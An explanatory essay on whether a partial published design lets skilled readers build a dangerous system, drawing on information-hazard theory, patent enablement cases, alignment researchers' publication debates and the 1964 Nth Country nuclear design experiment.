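# Whether a published design lets others build the system without the designer

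## What does a published design contain, and what does it leave out?

Scientists, companies and governments sometimes produce designs that could do serious harm if misused, such as a weapon, a modified microbe, a way of breaking a cipher or a powerful AI system. They must then decide how much of the design to publish. Publication lets other researchers check the work and prepare defences, but it may also let people build a system they could not have built alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that people who find software flaws tend to publish them after warning the vendor, while researchers in biosecurity and nuclear security withhold much more.

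People often compromise by publishing a partial design, which leaves out some of what a reader would need to build the system. They often say that anyone able to build from it could have found the missing pieces in public sources. The strength of this defence depends on which pieces are missing and who is reading.

### Levels of disclosure

A team might, for example, build a neural network that learns from labelled recordings to name birds by their song. The team could publish its design at any of six levels of detail.

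| Level | What the team publishes | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| That it works | "A computer can name birds from their song" | Everything except the knowledge that the effort can succeed |
| Measured performance | It covers 200 species and gets 95 recordings in 100 right | The method, though the reader now has a target |
| General approach | Turn each recording into a picture of its pitches, then train an image-recognising network on the pictures | Which network, how many recordings, how to clean them |
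| Full specification | The network's exact layout, the list of recordings, every training setting | Working code, the recordings themselves, the computer time |
| Code or trained weights | The program files, or the weights, which are the numbers that training has set inside the network | With code alone, the recordings and the computer time; with weights and the code to run them, very little |
| Hands-on help | An engineer from the team spends a week with the newcomers | Whatever the engineer forgets to mention |

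The top row is an existence disclosure, in which the team announces that something can be done but withholds how. Even this helps a rival who had doubted whether the songs differed enough for a computer to tell them apart, because it removes that doubt.

Shevlane and Dafoe draw up a similar scale for AI research, running from basic insights through code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. They argue that each kind of output helps a different kind of reader. A strong insight most helps a very able group that was already close to it. Code matters more to a weaker group, since an able one could write the code from the paper. Trained networks matter most to people without the money to train their own.

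Publications rarely fit a single row of the table, either. An article may specify nine components exactly and only name the tenth. A publication may also move to a different row over time because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a paper without code often prompts other people to do further work that makes it easier to apply.

### What a builder needs besides information

Some items in the right-hand column are resources or skills rather than information. To rebuild the birdsong program from its full specification, a newcomer needs recordings of every species, including the rare ones, equipment to run the training, and enough money and time for a few failed attempts. The newcomer also needs practised skill, such as hearing that wind has spoiled a recording or noticing in the first hour that a training run has gone wrong. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice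 or other practitioners, not from written instructions. A capable implementer is a person or team with the skill and resources to build at least the published part of a design.

Shevlane and Dafoe use "sufficiency" for how much a publication itself provides of what a person needs to do harm. It ranges from papers that contain everything needed to papers that take a large investment and a good deal of complementary knowledge to use.

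These inputs can partly substitute for one another, which blurs the line between information and everything else. A blueprint is clearly information and a furnace is not, but a file of trained weights is harder to classify. It has the form of information, since anyone can copy it. Whoever downloads it also gets the benefit of computer time that somebody else paid for, so it is closer to a finished product than to a description of one.

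The distinction can help a government decide where to put its effort. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, recommends in its summary of writing on the subject that people first ask how large an effect a piece of knowledge could have. If the effect could be very large, they should then ask how rare the knowledge is. If few others have it or will soon find it, controlling the information makes sense. If it is already widespread, it is better to control what people do with it, as when a state outlaws building nuclear weapons, whose principles are no longer secret.

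### Dual-use work and information hazards

Dual-use work is research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Taken literally, that covers most of science, including the birdsong program, which would help a poacher look for a rare finch. Policy therefore tends to use a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". The definition that Nonlinear quotes limits it to life-sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield something that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. The word "directly" makes it hard to include a result that needs three more years of expert work before it can hurt anybody, and a partial design may be such a result.

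The broader term is information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but does not try to say how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Three of his categories bear on published designs.

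- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even when no detailed specification goes with it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at an especially potent possibility, even when the relevant ideas and data are already public.

The lower rows of the table are data hazards, and the upper rows are idea hazards. Bostrom suggests that the general idea may be enough for "a suitably prepared developer", because "the details can be figured out". If so, leaving out the details does little to stop that developer. The paper illustrates this possibility with fission bombs and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but does not measure how often it holds or how many developers are suitably prepared.

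The attention hazard weakens another defence of publication, that everything in it was already public. An adversary with countless ways of doing harm has to search a long time for an effective one. A paper that assembles five public facts and shows that they are dangerous together shortens that search.

### The patent test

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. Since 1790, American law has required the published description to be good enough for a skilled reader to make and use the invention, a requirement lawyers call enablement.

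According to *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, a US patent need not teach what is well known in the field and "preferably omits" it. A patent is therefore a deliberately incomplete design. The law allows it to leave some experimentation to the reader, provided that the experimentation is not "undue".

The leading case on what counts as undue is *In re Wands* (1988). The patent office had rejected claims to a method of detecting a hepatitis B protein with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies from a single line of cloned cells. Anyone following the description would have to make many cell lines and test them to find a suitable one. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the rejection and set out eight factors for such disputes:

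1. the breadth of the claims;
2. the nature of the invention;
3. the state of existing knowledge;
4. the level of ordinary skill in the field;
5. how predictable the field is;
6. how much direction the inventor gives;
7. whether there are working examples;
8. how much experimentation remains.

Most of these factors favored the applicants. The description gave considerable guidance, the methods were well known, and people in the field were highly skilled. The applicants had also run the whole procedure three times and obtained at least one suitable antibody each time. Making and screening cell lines was laborious but routine in the field.

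Courts have set no numerical threshold for the eighth factor. The USPTO manual records one case in which about $50,000 and six to twelve months of studies did not by themselves amount to undue experimentation. In another, a skilled programmer could write the missing program in four hours, which the court found reasonable. In a third, the court called one to two person-years of programming "clearly unreasonable". Guidance matters more than time, so a long period of routine work can be acceptable if the patent shows how to proceed.

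Several of the older cases in the manual read like disputes over partial designs. In *In re Donohue* (1977), the description failed because it gave too little information about a single box in a diagram, labelled "LOGIC". That box was the bottleneck, the part that would-be builders are least likely to solve unaided, and publishing the rest did not make up for it. In *In re Scarbrough* (1974), the application described the system's parts only by generic name and overall function. According to the manual, that case shows that even if every component is old, it may not be obvious how to connect them into the new whole. A design is therefore not necessarily public just because all its pieces are.

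The argument made in *In re Brandstadter* (1973) is even closer to the defence that publishers of partial designs offer. Expert witnesses swore that a skilled engineer "could design or construct" the missing parts of a message-switching system. The court gave their statements little weight because they contained almost no facts. The witnesses did not say how many programmers the job would take, how many hours they would need, or how skilled they would have to be. It is fair to expect the same details from publishers.

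### Who the skilled reader is

The test assumes that the reader is a "person having ordinary skill in the art", who already knows the field's common methods and can carry them out. The law therefore takes for granted the tacit knowledge that a beginner lacks. Because the assumed reader has only ordinary skill, an examiner may discount testimony from a more skilled witness, who would need less experimentation. Where an invention spans two fields, the assumed reader is a team with a person skilled in each.

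The document must also be sufficient without the inventor's help. In *In re Brown* (1973), an expert had written the missing program, but only after several meetings with the inventor. Nobody had established that the inventor passed on nothing extra, so the program did not show that the written description was enough. However, some inventions cannot be reproduced from a written description alone. When two new antibiotics depended on a particular microorganism, a court accepted in 1970 that no one could describe in writing how to obtain it from nature, and that the inventors could meet the disclosure requirement by placing a sample in a public depository.

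Examiners judge whether a patent contains enough detail by what skilled people in the field knew on the filing date. The USPTO manual notes that a description too thin to enable anyone in 1990 might have been sufficient in 1996. Similarly, a dangerous design published with parts missing can become buildable as skilled people learn more, even if its author publishes nothing more.

The test does not establish how many such readers exist or whether they could have built the invention without the document. A separate rule partly addresses the second question, since a patentable invention must not be obvious to the same skilled person. A valid patent therefore describes, roughly, something its reader can build but would not readily have thought of. That reader is in or near the middle group, the people who can use a publication but could not discover its content themselves.

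### Broad claims and trained systems

In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to Amgen's patent on antibodies that block PCSK9, a protein that hinders the body's removal of LDL cholesterol. Amgen gave the exact amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that does the same job, potentially millions. It offered two methods for making the rest. The "roadmap" described the company's own trial-and-error procedure step by step, and "conservative substitution" told scientists to alter antibodies known to work and test whether the altered ones worked too. The Court unanimously held that these methods were "little more than two research assignments".

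Amgen's readers, like those in *Wands*, would have had to make antibodies and test them. The cases came out differently in large part because Amgen claimed more, and in the Court's words, "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Amgen's patent failed because it did not show how to make the whole class of antibodies, but it did contain 26 working sequences. Somebody who wants to cause harm needs only one version that works, even a crude one, so a publication could fail the legal test badly and still be dangerous.

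AI makes the test harder to apply for another reason. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026), an article from a patent law firm, asks how a description can enable others to reproduce a system whose behaviour "emerges unpredictably from training rather than deliberate design". The patent office's appeal board is still working out the answer. The birdsong team, for example, might publish every setting it chose and still be unable to explain why the trained network tells two warblers apart. A newcomer could follow the specification and get a network that behaves somewhat differently. Sharing the weights would remove that uncertainty.

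### Do patents teach enough in practice?

By law, a patent must enable skilled readers to make and use the invention. The best direct evidence on whether patents do this comes from asking scientists. Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers, most of them academics. Of those who had turned to patents for technical information, 60% found something useful. But of all those who had read patents, only 38% thought that they or a colleague could recreate the invention without additional information, and some of them added "sometimes".

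Respondents complained that patents omitted steps and "subtle tricks and procedures", and required proprietary materials that nobody could buy. Several suspected that the inventors had left things out on purpose. One industry researcher still trusted patents more than journal articles, because academics "purposely remove essential steps" to stop rivals catching up.

The 38% reflects respondents' opinions, and some respondents said they had never tried to reproduce anything. The question was also stricter than the law, which allows a reasonable amount of experimentation. Ouellette also examined particular carbon-nanotube patents and found, consistent with the survey, that they contained useful details absent from the scientific literature but omitted others that a reader would need to replicate the work without significant effort. In *Who reads patents?*, Ouellette (2017) found that researchers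 in biotechnology and chemistry turn to patents for technical information more than other researchers do.

Weak descriptions get through partly because patent examiners, as Stanford Law School's *Patent Law's Disclosure Standards and AI* describes them, work under tight time limits and often put novelty and obviousness ahead of the quality of the disclosure. A patent also doesn't guarantee that anyone has built the invention. Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, explains that American patents may lawfully report experiments that never took place, so long as they present them as predictions. Nobody had built a light amplifier when Gould applied to patent one, and in 1987 a court held that this alone was not a reason to refuse the patent. A detailed specification can therefore contain errors that a reader discovers only by trying to build the invention.

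Better descriptions seem to affect what other people go on to make. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compares patents from strict and lenient examiners, to whom applications are assigned more or less arbitrarily. Patents from lenient examiners had poorer disclosures and led to significantly less follow-on innovation. Because the assignment was largely random, the comparison is good evidence that detail itself matters. It is less direct evidence about copying, because the study measured new work that built on a patent, and a reader can learn enough from a description to invent something related without being able to rebuild the original.

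## What is the argument that capable implementers can work out the rest?

People who defend the publication of a partial design usually argue along these lines:

1. Using the published part takes a certain level of skill, S.
2. Anyone with skill S can get the missing part from public sources.
3. People with skill S could therefore have managed without the publication, so it adds little for them.
4. People without skill S cannot use the published part, so it adds nothing for them.
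5. Publishing the part therefore does little harm.

The argument is appealing because it covers every reader. In the birdsong case, S might be the ability to train an image-recognising network. Readers without that ability can't use the team's article, and readers who have it already know how to collect and clean recordings.

### Two opposite conclusions from one premise

Other people also assume that skilled readers can work out the missing part, but conclude that leaving it out protects nobody and that a partial design is therefore as dangerous as a complete one.

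AI researchers drew both conclusions in 2019, when they were arguing about programs that write human-like text. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, which generates fake news, to study the threat and help people guard against it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the team defended publication partly by arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own model anyway. Two master's students at Brown University used the same premise to argue that partial publication is futile. To prove it, they rebuilt GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI was withholding.

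People who think partial publication is futile can still disagree about what to do instead. The Brown students released their copy. But Bostrom suggests that a well-prepared developer can figure out the details from a general idea, which is, if anything, a reason to withhold the idea too.

### Completing a design and originating it

The argument that publication is harmless goes wrong at step 3, which is about arriving at the design without the publication, whereas premise 2 is about filling the gaps in a design the reader already has. Many people who can fill those gaps could never have come up with the design themselves.

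| Reader | Nothing published | Partial design published | Whole design published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can originate the design and complete it | Can build | Can build | Can build |
| Can complete it but not originate it | Cannot build | Can build | Can build |
| Can use the published part but not fill the gaps | Cannot build | Cannot build | Can build |
| Cannot use even the published part | Cannot build | Cannot build | Cannot build |

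In effect, premise 2 says that anyone who can use the published part of the design can also fill in the gaps. If that is true, leaving out the details is futile, because publishing them would help only people who could already work them out. But publication is harmless only if everyone who can complete the design could also have come up with it themselves, and the premise gives no reason to believe that.

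Suppose the birdsong program consists of one clever idea, turning recordings into pictures, and a lot of routine engineering. If the team publishes only the idea, any competent programmer can work out the rest, so the usual defence is true. But most of those programmers would never have thought of the idea, so the article has in effect given them the program. If the team publishes only the engineering, the defence is false because most programmers cannot work out the idea, yet the team has given away very little.

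Shevlane and Dafoe draw the same distinction for AI research. They write that many actors may be able to recreate a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the paper's original insights.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is a way of judging whether a publication will help attackers more than it helps defenders. It begins with counterfactual possession, which means that an attacker would get the knowledge even if the researchers did not publish it. This could happen in several ways:

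- The attacker discovers it independently. The chance of this depends on how much expertise and money potential attackers have.
- Another attacker passes it on, so that a single discovery serves many people.
- A different research group publishes it.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and should not excuse publishing on the ground that another group might publish anyway or that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This makes sense because if every group publishes on the ground that another is about to, the knowledge comes out even when all of them would have preferred to withhold it. But a group that follows this rule alone gives up the benefits of publishing and may delay attackers by only a few weeks.

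The next factor in the framework is the attackers' capacity to absorb and apply the research. Attackers have to notice and understand the publication, and it has to contain enough of what they need. Sometimes they can also use defensive knowledge to attack, as when the design of a detector shows people how to evade it.

A publication therefore helps the middle group most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this group's range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", which starts at the skill needed to apply the knowledge and ends at the skill needed to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme cases in which it widens:

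- In the "Einstein" case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. Publication then helps even very capable people, because they would not have discovered it either.
- The "script kiddie" case takes its name from novices who run attack programs that other people wrote. Applying the knowledge takes very little expertise, so the zone stretches down to include beginners.

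In the capable-implementer argument, applying the published part takes the same level of skill, S, as discovering it. This leaves no middle group of people who could apply it but could not have discovered it. That is correct only when discovering the published part is no harder than using it. If it were extremely hard to discover and trivially easy to apply, the middle group would include almost everybody.

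Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication by its most capable potential abuser. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but many other actors have less talent and computing power.

The same questions apply to defenders. Publishing a discovery does little for defence if the defenders would have made it anyway, as may happen in some AI cases, where they are large technology companies with many researchers. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. AI misuse often exploits useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone,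 which are even harder to change than locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, more often than it does in computer security. They reason from examples and do not measure how large the middle group is. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, so a publication that does badly on their framework might still be worthwhile.

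### Does the same skill supply the missing part?

Premise 2 is worded as if skill were a single quantity, but most projects need several kinds. A programmer who trains networks well may not notice a warbler's song mislabelled as a wren's. The unexplained "LOGIC" box in the *Donohue* patent was this kind of gap.

AI research provides some evidence that people can have one of the abilities needed to build a system and lack another. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, writes that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, sometimes have ideas for making AI more powerful but often have neither the desire nor the ability to test them. Marius and Lawrence, two alignment researchers who wrote in 2023 about studying the inner workings of neural networks, observe that most advances in AI had come from broad insights and trial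 and error, and that the people who understood networks in most detail were generally not the ones making them more capable. These are impressions from people in the field. An organisation can also hire people with the skills it lacks, so a gap that stops one person may only mean some delay and expense for a company or a state.

If some readers can implement a design but can't work out the missing details, leaving those details out protects against them. That gives the publisher a better defence than the usual one, that anyone could work out the rest. It is hard to use both defences together, because saying that anyone could work out the dangerous part undermines the reassurance that it was removed.

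### Finding an idea and checking it

Many people who could confirm that an idea works would not have picked it out beforehand. Beren notes that the history of machine learning is full of clever ideas that failed and successful ideas that sounded stupid to almost everyone at first. Because researchers can rarely publish failures, an apparent gap in the literature may be something several doctoral students have already tried and given up on.

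Someone working from public sources therefore has a long list of candidate ideas and little information about which ones work. Publishing a design that successfully uses one of them saves readers from searching for one that works, even if the idea was already public. Several alignment researchers have argued against excessive secrecy about untested ideas on the grounds that there are too many for any one to be worth much until someone has shown that it works. The same reasoning supports caution about publishing ideas that have been shown to work.

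Conjecture, an AI company, applied this reasoning in an internal secrecy policy that it published in 2022. The policy covers new techniques for training networks faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, an already published technique, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

### Public facts that nobody has put together

"Available in public sources" can mean that someone has explained the answer in a textbook, or only that its parts appear in separate articles with different readers. The information scientist Don Swanson found a well-known example of the second case in the 1980s. About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in response to cold, and about 1,000 dealt with dietary fish oil. The two groups of articles were almost entirely unconnected, although both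 discussed blood thickness, platelet clumping and blood vessel reactions. Swanson connected them and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

Nobody had proposed this before, although many doctors could have followed the reasoning. In a later letter, Swanson cited a controlled trial in 32 patients at Albany Medical College, which concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. The trial was small, but it suggests that the connection was more than a coincidence of wording.

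Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, retraced Swanson's discovery and developed computer methods to help people make similar ones. They already knew what Swanson had found, so they showed that skilled people can reconstruct a discovery from public sources once they know the result, as a reader with a partial design does. Their success is much weaker evidence that they would have found the connection unprompted.

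Beren recalls colleagues who would describe an idea as too dangerous to share. When Beren eventually heard the idea, it had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. The colleagues had failed to find the published work, but they had also come up with the idea independently.

### How often would someone else have found it?

People have often invented the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who calls such cases common.

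It is difficult to say how common independent discovery is. One well-known list contains nearly 150 examples, but Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists only show that duplication is possible. Their compilers were looking for duplicates and did not count the discoveries that only one person made.

In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024), John Wentworth asked for the opposite, discoveries that nobody else was close to making. A participant in the discussion replied that such cases are hard to verify. If scientists accept a discovery at once, their field may have been ready for it, and others may have been close to making it too. If they neglect it, as they did Mendel's laws of heredity, others may rediscover it decades later, in which case the original discovery made little difference.

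A design is probably less likely to have a second inventor if other people haven't seen the problem it solves. Several groups were working toward the transistor before Bell Labs built one. Claude Shannon's theory of information looks different, because most engineers had assumed that each kind of message needed its own kind of channel, so they weren't looking for a single measure of information that applied to all messages.

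Even if inventors often arrive at the same design independently, that would not show that publication is harmless. Gray was already developing telephones and was one of the few people who might have beaten Bell. An ordinary telegraph engineer could certainly have built a telephone from Bell's patent, but Gray's case is no evidence that such an engineer would have invented one.

### The dispute among alignment researchers

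Alignment researchers often run into this problem, because understanding AI systems better may help people both control them and make them more powerful. Some have responded by publishing much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, explained in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it had decided to keep most of its results internal unless staff saw a specific reason to release them.

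MIRI was mainly worried about insights whose consequences nobody can predict. Some would be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, which makes results more trustworthy but does not make computers faster. Others might be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself but was central to developing the programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so it preferred to wait. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to share nothing. MIRI expected the policy to reduce outside feedback and make recruiting and fundraising harder. It also accepted that the longer it waited, the more likely other people were to find the same results.

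Some alignment researchers go further and urge their colleagues not to post any AI research in public. They argue that a published idea mostly reaches people trying to make AI more powerful, who far outnumber those trying to make it safe. They also object to posting ideas that are "already out there", since a new post draws more attention to them.

Beren thinks this attitude rests on a "great man" theory of science, in which a lone genius makes the decisive discovery. In most fields, progress comes from many people building on one another's work, and few of them can be identified in advance. Einstein was a patent clerk, and would have had little to work with if the professors at a few elite universities had kept physics to themselves. Secrecy also deprives people of criticism, so they overrate their own ideas. Beren would keep an idea secret only with strong evidence that it substantially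 advances AI, works in real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no particular value for safety.

Other critics of secrecy make a rough calculation. If ten people work on making AI more powerful for every equally able person who works on safety, then moving every safety researcher to the first group would speed up that group's work by about a tenth. By their estimate, a ban on publishing might slow safety research by half. Defenders of secrecy point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. The two sides still disagree about how much it accelerated the field.

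Beren's argument at least addresses the right question, whether others would have originated the idea. It is most convincing for ordinary ideas. Marius and Lawrence point out that a few findings, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, matter far more than all the rest. Publishing five minor results without harm therefore teaches a researcher little about the risk of publishing a major one. They found two papers on improving AI whose authors confirmed that a study of language models' inner workings by the AI company Anthropic had been a core motivation. They knew of very few other such cases. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a model design that had alarmed some safety researchers for this reason. One participant in the discussion thought the case should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

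Marius and Lawrence recommend showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. The researchers they consulted disagreed. Richard favoured publishing almost everything. Lucius expected that any understanding deep enough to make AI safe would also carry a high risk of making it much more powerful, and wanted confidentiality arrangements in place early. Neel thought that if publishing a piece of research would do harm, it was usually better to work on something else.

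The pseudonymous *My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes an extreme position in favor of openness, arguing that secrets always get out and that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. The point about leaks has some support. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. The claim about danger is much weaker. When a critic asked what would happen if somebody published an easy recipe for a new pandemic, the author replied that the relevant biology had been public for decades. But that biology had evidently not given everyone a usable recipe. The critic put the present chance that a person with a school education in biology, $10,000 and six months could make such a virus at about zero, and asked whether the author would raise it to 90%. The author would not agree to that and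 proposed giving the knowledge to governments instead.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, makes a more moderate case for openness about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work). The author used to fear that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. That eases the worry about motivating rivals, but it is a poor reason to give them a design, because a determined rival may still lack the idea that makes it work.

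### When the argument holds

Publishing part of a design does little harm when nearly everyone who could use that part already has it or would soon work it out themselves. This is most plausible for routine engineering and for problems that many groups are visibly close to solving. For the harm to stay small, the publication must also not reveal which of many public ideas works.

Withholding part of a design is futile only if users of the published part already have the skills to work out the rest, the sources they need are easy to find and combine, and they can check their guesses quickly. A programmer working on birdsong who lacks one training setting can try ten values overnight, so omitting it protects nothing. An omission protects much more if each attempt takes months and a failure gives no clue to its cause.

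If readers could fill the gaps and could also have come up with the published part themselves, publishing or withholding the design makes little difference. If they could fill the gaps but could not have come up with the published part, leaving out details does not help, and the publisher has to decide whether to release the design at all. A publisher who says that anyone could work out the rest should give the facts about staff, skill and time that the witnesses in *Brandstadter* left out, first for the missing part and then for the published part.

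## Could physicists design a nuclear weapon from open literature?

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, ran a rare test of whether skilled readers could work something out from public sources. It asked a few young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb using only unclassified literature.

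The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Analysts had once talked about the "fourth country", meaning whichever state got the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to talk about an "Nth country", since nobody knew how many more there would be. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

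Most of the evidence comes from two heavily censored laboratory reports. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the designers' account, a critique by two weapons physicists and a cost estimate. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) records the briefing the three gave to government agencies after the experiment. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, published the second report in January 2025.

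### How the experiment worked

The laboratory wanted to know whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The weapon had to be powerful enough that having only a few would change a small country's standing with other states.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, working half time. Robert Selden joined them full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had received doctorates in 1964 for work in other branches of physics. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one, but he knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

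The designers could use any unclassified source they found. They could also ask for calculations and experiments if they specified exactly what they wanted. Laboratory staff ran the calculations on the laboratory's computers and gave the designers the results, but not the programs. The experiments were hypothetical, and the staff reported how they would have turned out.

All these exchanges went through a committee in writing. The designers were working inside a weapons laboratory, where an expert could easily give something away by reacting to an idea. Frank listed "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" among the well-known ways secrets leak. Writing guarded against this and left a record of everything the staff told the designers. The committee answered only what the designers asked. Frank compared it to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston, but not that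 the tourist is driving the wrong way.

The isolation was imperfect, and the designers kept a list of possible leaks. Selden once heard a physicist in the next office say "detonation" and hurried away. The designers also tried to guess what an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk was, though they admitted that they would probably have ignored it anywhere but a weapons laboratory. They thought none of these incidents mattered much.

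The rule about writing also held them back. They spent a lot of time wording their requests and interpreting the replies, and early on they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. Frank thought the lack of discussion was a serious handicap, because the designers never had to explain and defend their ideas to equally talented people with different backgrounds.

### Did the design work?

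The designers finished their first complete design in December 1965 and spent most of 1966 improving it. The project took three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. In April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test, in which its staff told the designers what would have happened if someone had built and exploded the device. The committee then gave a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

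Censors removed the test results from both reports. The historian Wellerstein (2012) argued in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that people were therefore wrong to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Nothing in the 1967 report showed that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work. In the uncensored part of the critique, the two weapons physicists, who used better computer programs than the designers, reported different answers for two important numbers and wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted".

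The documents from 2025 make it fairly clear that the laboratory thought the bomb would have exploded, which answers part of this objection. In the briefing, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that this was not secret. A State Department announcement from the time also called the result a workable design.

The likely size of the explosion is much less clear. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein points out that this could mean many things, and suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. He also thinks the hardest part of designing a bomb is knowing that it will perform as expected. The United States and the Soviet Union got that confidence from a very large number of test explosions, which a new nuclear state would not have.

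### What the designers started with

The Livermore designers compared themselves with the scientists who built the first bombs at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Los Alamos had far more people, including some of the world's best physicists, and the urgency of war, but the Livermore team had two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and knew that a bomb could work. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, who testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off.

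The designers also had a published outline. They divided their progress into three levels of understanding, the first being the basic concepts, and wrote that a 1960 report on the spread of nuclear weapons was already at that level. They therefore worked out most of the details of their design themselves, but not the idea behind it. The experiment is good evidence that able people could complete a very sketchy public design, but weaker evidence that they could have started from nothing.

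When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have designed the weapon, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and it was even stricter in choosing postdoctoral researchers, who had to be able to do independent research. He put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. That is still a quarter of the profession, so a government that wanted a bomb could probably find three such people.

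The time the designers took is a poor guide to how long a real team would need. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting, and wrote that they could have finished the other much sooner. The two critics remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. But a real team would have to run its own experiments, and some would fail for reasons unrelated to the design.

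The experiment also had only one team. Without a second team that had part of a real design, the laboratory could not measure how much time such a document would have saved.

### Designing a weapon and producing one

Under the rules, the designers had to assume that any material could be made into any shape. This let the laboratory study design separately from manufacturing, but it left out most of what a country must do to get a bomb.

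| What a country needs | How the experiment dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that a bomb is possible | Public since 1945 |
| The basic concepts | In the open literature by 1960 |
| A detailed design | The designers' task |
| Large calculations | Laboratory staff ran them on request |
| Experiments on components | Laboratory staff supplied hypothetical results |
| Plutonium or enriched uranium | Assumed |
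| Finished parts | Assumed |
| A test explosion | Simulated |

Frank included a colleague's estimate of what the missing steps would cost. Plutonium was the largest expense. A reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million in dollars of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. That staff would do more work in a week than the designers did in the whole experiment. The estimate also included a weapons factory of about ten buildings.

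For a country with competent physicists, the main obstacle was thus obtaining plutonium, and publishing more about design would have done little to remove it. A group that already had the material would not face that obstacle. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden said that a terrorist group might manage to build a bomb if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

Making the parts takes skill as well as money. The final design contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, according to the National Security Archive, but nobody tried to build it. Wellerstein notes that a real team would have to cast explosives, shape dangerous metals and assemble the device without a fatal accident.

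After the war, many people believed that the atomic bomb had a secret that someone could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. In his introduction to the briefing, Frank agreed that stolen blueprints might convey "some basic facts about fission weapons", but said most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to pass on and at least as important to a design programme. The National Security Archive connects this to tacit knowledge and cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argue that weapons skills can be lost.

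His remark also suggests a limit to what we can learn from the experiment about partial designs. The Livermore physicists had no blueprint and spent two and a half years learning how a weapon works. By the end, they could probably have found the mistakes in a stolen drawing or adapted it to different materials. Someone given the drawing on the first day could have done neither, and might still have needed much of that time to learn how.

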